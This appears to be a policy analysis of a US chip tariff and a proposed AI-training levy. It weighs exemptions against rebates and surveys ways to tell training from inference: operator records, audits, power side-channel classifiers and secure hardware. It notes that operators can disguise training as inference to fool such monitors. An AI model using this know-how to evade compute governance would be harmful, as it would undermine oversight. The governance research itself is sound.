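| Exempt use in the United States | How CBP describes it |
|---|---|
| Data centers | More than 100 megawatts of new load for AI inference, training, simulation or synthetic data |
| Repairs and replacements | No further definition |
| Research and development | Systematic study or application of knowledge, including work on prototypes |
| Startups | "Emerging growth" companies, a category in securities law |
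| Consumer electronics outside data centers | Gaming, personal computers, workstations, cars |
| Civil industry outside data centers | Factory robots, industrial machinery |
| Public sector | No further definition |

The Secretary of Commerce can exempt other uses that strengthen the American technology supply chain. Baker McKenzie (2026), a law firm, noted in January that the proclamation gave no details of how that exemption would work.

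These exemptions depend on where the chips go and what kind of organization uses them. None separates training from inference, and the data center definition includes both. In practice, the tariff may favor training. A developer training a frontier model on 100,000 H200s would need roughly 145 megawatts, enough to import the chips tax-free as a data center. A bank using 10,000 of them to answer customers' questions would need only about 15 megawatts. If it fit none of the other categories, it would owe $100 million in tariffs, assuming the chips cost $40,000 each. An AI developer with an equally small site could plausibly claim the research exemption.

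To claim an exemption, the importer files the shipment under the tariff heading for that use. Gastelum, who writes for a customs broker, recommends supporting the claim with a statement of use, dated before the chips enter the country and signed by the person who decides how they will be used. Another broker's form, Deringer's *Semiconductor Articles Declaration* (2026), requires the importer's signature and warns that failing to pay duties owed can lead to CBP action. The proclamation let the Secretary of Commerce decide whether to require formal certificates of use. EY (2026) advised importers to start keeping such records anyway and to separate exempt from taxable uses in their purchasing and logistics.

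Customs officials have experience with relief that depends on how goods are used. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, CBP makes importers keep and submit proof of actual use under other exemptions, such as the one for farm machinery. But neither the proclamation nor CBP's filing guidance for the chip tariff has a rule for chips that move from an exempt use to a taxable one after import. For example, a chip might spend a year in an exempt data center and then move to one too small to have qualified.

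The tariff has raised very little of the money it might have. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, reports that importers brought in $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 and paid almost no tariff on them. Hsiao attributes this to the data center exemption, though the narrow performance bands must also have contributed. Importers could avoid the tariff legally by using the chips in large data centers or by buying more powerful ones, so the figure isn't evidence of fraud.

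The exemption may not last. Stan (2026), in *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, reported that the Commerce Department was due to give the president a review of the data center chip market by July 1 and still hadn't published one in late August. In October, the technology industry group CCIA described the exemption as still under review in *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026). It urged the government to keep the exemption, drop the 100-megawatt minimum and apply the same relief to other tariffs. This fits Albrecht's prediction that one exemption leads companies to lobby for more.

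In November, the Office of the US Trade Representative proposed new tariffs on goods from 14 economies (USTR, 2026). The draft for Taiwan would exempt servers, processors and memory chips whatever their use, but power supplies and fans only if they are for civil aircraft, according to the Taiwanese news report *301草案細節曝光 AI伺服器擬豁免* (羅, 2026). Relief for a whole type of product is much easier to police than relief that depends on use, because a customs officer inspecting a server can't see what it will compute.

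### Relief by type of chip

A government could apply that idea to a chip levy by taxing the chips that are best for training and exempting those built mainly for inference. Officials would check each chip's specifications when it left the factory or crossed the border, and wouldn't need to track it afterward.

Nvidia's H20 shows what such a chip could look like. Nvidia designed it for China after the United States limited the performance of chips sold there. At a common precision, an H20 does about 148 trillion operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for an H100. But its memory is faster, delivering about 4,000 gigabytes a second instead of 3,350.

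That combination suits inference. Suppose a model has 32 billion parameters, which take up 64 gigabytes. Reading them all from memory for each token takes at least 16 milliseconds on an H20 and 19 on an H100. A chip can write many answers at once and share each reading among them, until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. Arithmetic usually limits the speed of pretraining, so the H20 is much slower at it. Matching the arithmetic of 100,000 H100s would take about 670,000 H20s. Even if H20s cost only $10,000 each, the developer would pay $6.7 billion for them to avoid a $1 billion levy on $4 billion worth of H100s.

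An exemption for chips like the H20 would therefore do little to encourage untaxed pretraining, but it would benefit reinforcement learning. A developer could generate its rollouts on exempt chips and use taxed ones only to update the parameters. It could also use exempt chips to generate synthetic data, run evaluations and run AI agents that do research. In the earlier example of a developer with 100,000 chips, these four activities used 19,000 of its 50,000 research chips. Moving them to exempt chips would save up to $47.5 million a year if those chips did the work equally well.

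Chipmakers would also design products around the tax. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with an export limit, and a $10,000 exemption would give it and its rivals a reason to design chips that qualify. Officials could lower the limit as new chips appeared, but it would still sort chips by what they do well rather than by how their owners use them.

### What operators' records could show

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposed that cloud companies should help governments enforce AI rules by keeping records and checking what customers do. It argued that these companies could often tell large-scale training from inference without looking at a customer's data, using information they mostly already had, such as how many chips a customer rents and how much the chips communicate with each other.

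Researchers have since tried to do this automatically with telemetry, which is data from the chip such as how busy it is and how much power it draws. The test set for *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) contains 93 training workloads, 40 inference workloads and 19 unrelated to machine learning. The researchers disguised 59 of the training workloads as something else, which makes the test more useful to a tax authority than one without disguised workloads.

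Gathering the data can also slow the work being monitored. The same paper cites another method, WAVE, that identifies inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy by reading detailed counters inside the chip. It adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours. An auditor might use it on a short sample of work, but a data center that serves customers could not leave it on.

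A bigger problem is that the companies with the best records would often be the ones claiming the refund. Google and Meta own the data centers where they train their models. Even a cloud company that trains no models would have little reason to question a customer who described a job as inference, because the refund would go to the cloud company first.

Sales records are harder to fake because someone outside the company has a copy. Suppose a developer claims relief for 50,000 chips that serve customers. Auditors add up the tokens it billed to customers or supplied to free users, measure how many tokens a chip produces in an hour, and find that 40,000 chips would have been enough. The levy on the other 10,000 is $25 million a year. The developer might have a good explanation, such as spare capacity for busy hours, but it would have to show those chips were idle the rest of the time.

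This check is rough, because a chip's output depends on the model and the length of the conversation. It works best if the law taxes frontier developers on everything except serving customers, because the test is then whether an outside customer received the output. If the law exempted all inference, a developer could also claim the exemption for its internal agents and rollouts, and no customer would have a record of either.

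### Measuring the chips themselves

An inspector who doesn't trust the operator's records could measure the electricity the chips use. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a current sensor on the power supply of a single H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, at ten million readings a second, while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. A classifier then sorted the recordings into training, inference and other work, and was right 97% of the time on models it hadn't seen before. An operator can fake or replay a chip's own telemetry, but the sensor doesn't rely on that telemetry.

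An error rate of 3% is low enough for estimating an honest company's tax bill. Suppose a developer uses 30% of its chip time for training, and the classifier mistakes 3% of training for inference and 3% of inference for training. The classifier would put the training share at 31.2%. If the levy on the developer's 100,000 chips is $250 million a year before relief, its bill would be $78 million instead of $75 million. Defining training correctly matters far more than an error of that size.

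Dishonest operators are harder to police. The 97% figure comes from workloads that ran normally. Gargiulo recorded another 680 examples in which training imitated inference, using four strategies. A tax authority would care most about results on such examples, because a company seeking a false refund would adapt its software to whatever test officials used.

Measurements of a whole data center's power use could be harder to fool. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, so the site's power rises and falls in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even as it drifts, using a meter outside the chips. The paper also estimates what an operator would have to spend to hide a run. A single meter would be much cheaper than a sensor on every chip. But the paper tests the detector on simulated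 power data, and some other loads can look like training.

A company could declare what each group of its chips was doing, and the tax authority could check a sample of the declarations, as tax audits usually do, rather than identify every job from scratch. Having made a declaration, the company would also find it harder to change its account later. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) explores this approach by comparing the current a GPU draws with the work its operator has declared.

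Gargiulo found training especially easy to recognize by the step that updates the parameters. Generating a rollout has no such step, so even a perfect sensor measuring the current wouldn't show whether the output was going to a customer or into the next model. Power measurements therefore suit a law that taxes parameter updates, but if the law also covers rollouts and research agents, officials need other evidence of where the output goes.

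According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), classifiers can currently distinguish training from inference, but this could change as the two come to use more similar computations. FlexHEG, a proposed type of secure hardware, could address this in the long term by keeping a trustworthy record of a chip's work and proving that the chip had not performed certain operations. It is still at an early design stage.

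Most of this research is meant for international agreements, in which governments would try to detect each other's secret training runs, but the same evidence would help with taxes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. One is security features in the chips, two are monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through protection for whistleblowers. An operator would have to defeat several layers to hide a violation. But much of the technology hasn't been built or hasn't been tested against determined opponents.

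A tax authority that had to start in 2027 could use only some of these methods:

| Evidence | Usable in 2027? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Type of chip | Yes | Inference chips can generate rollouts |
| Operator's work records | Yes | The claimant usually keeps them |
| Sales and usage records | Yes | Chips vary in how many tokens they produce |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Yes | Depends on people who know and will talk |
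| Power sensors | In trials | Disguised training, and rollouts |
| Secure hardware that accounts for its work | No | Still being designed |

The methods that are ready are mostly ordinary audit work. Auditing every company with a few chips would be too expensive, but only a few companies train frontier models. Lester estimated that perhaps twenty companies could noticeably advance AI, and officials could place permanent staff at that many. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic, with access to internal data on computing, suggest that outsiders can learn a lot this way, although Anthropic had agreed to let them in.

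### Moving and relabeling the work

The simplest way for a company to claim more relief than it deserves would be to relabel its work, for example by describing internal research as work for a customer that is actually a subsidiary. The law can deal with this by treating companies under common control as one taxpayer and counting only unrelated customers. It can't do much about gray areas, such as a programming agent that works for a customer while the developer collects its sessions for training.

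Checks at purchase can't catch a developer that buys chips intending to use them for inference and later switches them to training. Officials would need records of how the chips were used after purchase, or repeated inspections.

Companies could also divide training runs to stay under a size threshold. Sammet and Wale's method of adding the stages together works only if the company reports every stage, and a missing one might be hard to notice.

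Spreading the work over several data centers creates a similar gap, particularly if different companies own them. Each owner might honestly report a modest job without knowing that it was part of a frontier run. If the developer had to file a tax return listing the chips it used at every site, officials could check the owners' reports against it. This wouldn't help much with sites abroad unless the other government shared its records. Distance slows the exchange of updates between chips, which is a serious obstacle for pretraining but much less of one for rollouts.

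### When cheating would pay

Whether companies try any of this depends on how much they could gain and how likely they are to get caught. Suppose a developer buys 100,000 chips and plans to use them 70% of the time for serving and 30% for training. If it reports this split honestly, an exemption for serving saves it $700 million of the $1 billion levy. If it declares that all the chips are for serving, it saves another $300 million.

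Let p be the chance that officials discover the false claim, and suppose they then collect the $300 million plus a fine. Cheating stops paying, on average, when the expected fine matches the expected gain:

p × fine = (1 − p) × $300 million

If officials audit one company in five and find the false claim in half of those audits, p is 10%. The fine has to be at least $2.7 billion, or nine times the unpaid tax. Better detection brings it down quickly:

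| Chance of getting caught | Fine needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | $5.7 billion |
| 10% | $2.7 billion |
| 25% | $900 million |
| 50% | $300 million |
| 75% | $100 million |

A fine of several billion dollars may not deter a startup that would go bankrupt long before paying it off. It would also make mistakes costly. If officials wrongly fined 3% of honest companies, at a 10% detection rate each honest developer of this size could expect to lose about $90 million, or 13% of the relief it was entitled to. Heavy fines require strong evidence, and a classifier's prediction from a few seconds of electric current data isn't strong enough on its own.

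Auditing the largest developers every year would be a better approach. If p reached 75%, a fine of a third of the unpaid tax would be enough to deter evasion. Even an audit team costing $10 million a year per company would be cheap compared with the $75 million of tax this developer owes each year on its training.

The calculation assumes that companies care only about money. Executives may also fear prison, and a public company that lied to the tax authority might have to explain itself to its shareholders. Many engineers would have to keep quiet about a false claim on this scale, and any of them might report it for a whistleblower's reward. But a developer that believes it is close to a decisive lead might risk almost any fine.

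### Exemptions and rebates compared

A rebate makes this problem easier, because the government already has the money. The developer pays the $1 billion levy at purchase, which is $62.5 million for each of the 16 quarters in the chips' four-year life. An honest developer gets back $43.75 million of that each quarter for its serving. A developer that falsely claimed all of its work was serving could get another $18.75 million a quarter.

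Suppose a company caught making a false claim loses all later refunds on those chips but pays no fine. If the developer made a false claim in the first quarter, it would risk 15 future refunds, worth about $656 million, to gain $18.75 million. With a 3% chance of being caught, it would lose money on average. Under the exemption, deterring a false claim with the same 3% chance would require a fine of almost $10 billion.

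The threat of losing future refunds weakens as the chips get older. With three refunds left after the current one, the chance of detection has to be at least 12.5% for the threat to work. In the last quarter, the developer has no later refunds to lose, so the government would need an ordinary fine or would have to hold back some of the earlier refunds until a final audit. A company that only trains models is never entitled to refunds, so fines would have to deter it from the start.

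Auditors can also check a rebate claim against the company's logs, invoices and electricity bills for the work it did that quarter. If the company moves chips from serving to training, its next rebate is smaller. Under an exemption, officials would have to collect the unpaid tax afterward, from a company that might have sold the chips, sent them abroad or gone bankrupt.

Customs law already provides a refund, called drawback, that usually returns the duty on imported goods that a company later exports or destroys. The January 2026 proclamation rules out drawback for the chip tariff. The United States has therefore been using the form of relief that is harder to police, for a tariff that depends on facts much easier to establish than whether a chip is training a model.

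Waiting for refunds would hurt a small hospital or bank more than a large AI developer. Such small users are also the least likely to train a frontier model. A government could exempt them at purchase and charge the full remaining levy if they sold or rented the chips to a frontier developer. Frontier developers and the cloud companies that supply them would have to pay the levy first and claim refunds. Auditors could then spend most of their time on a few dozen companies.
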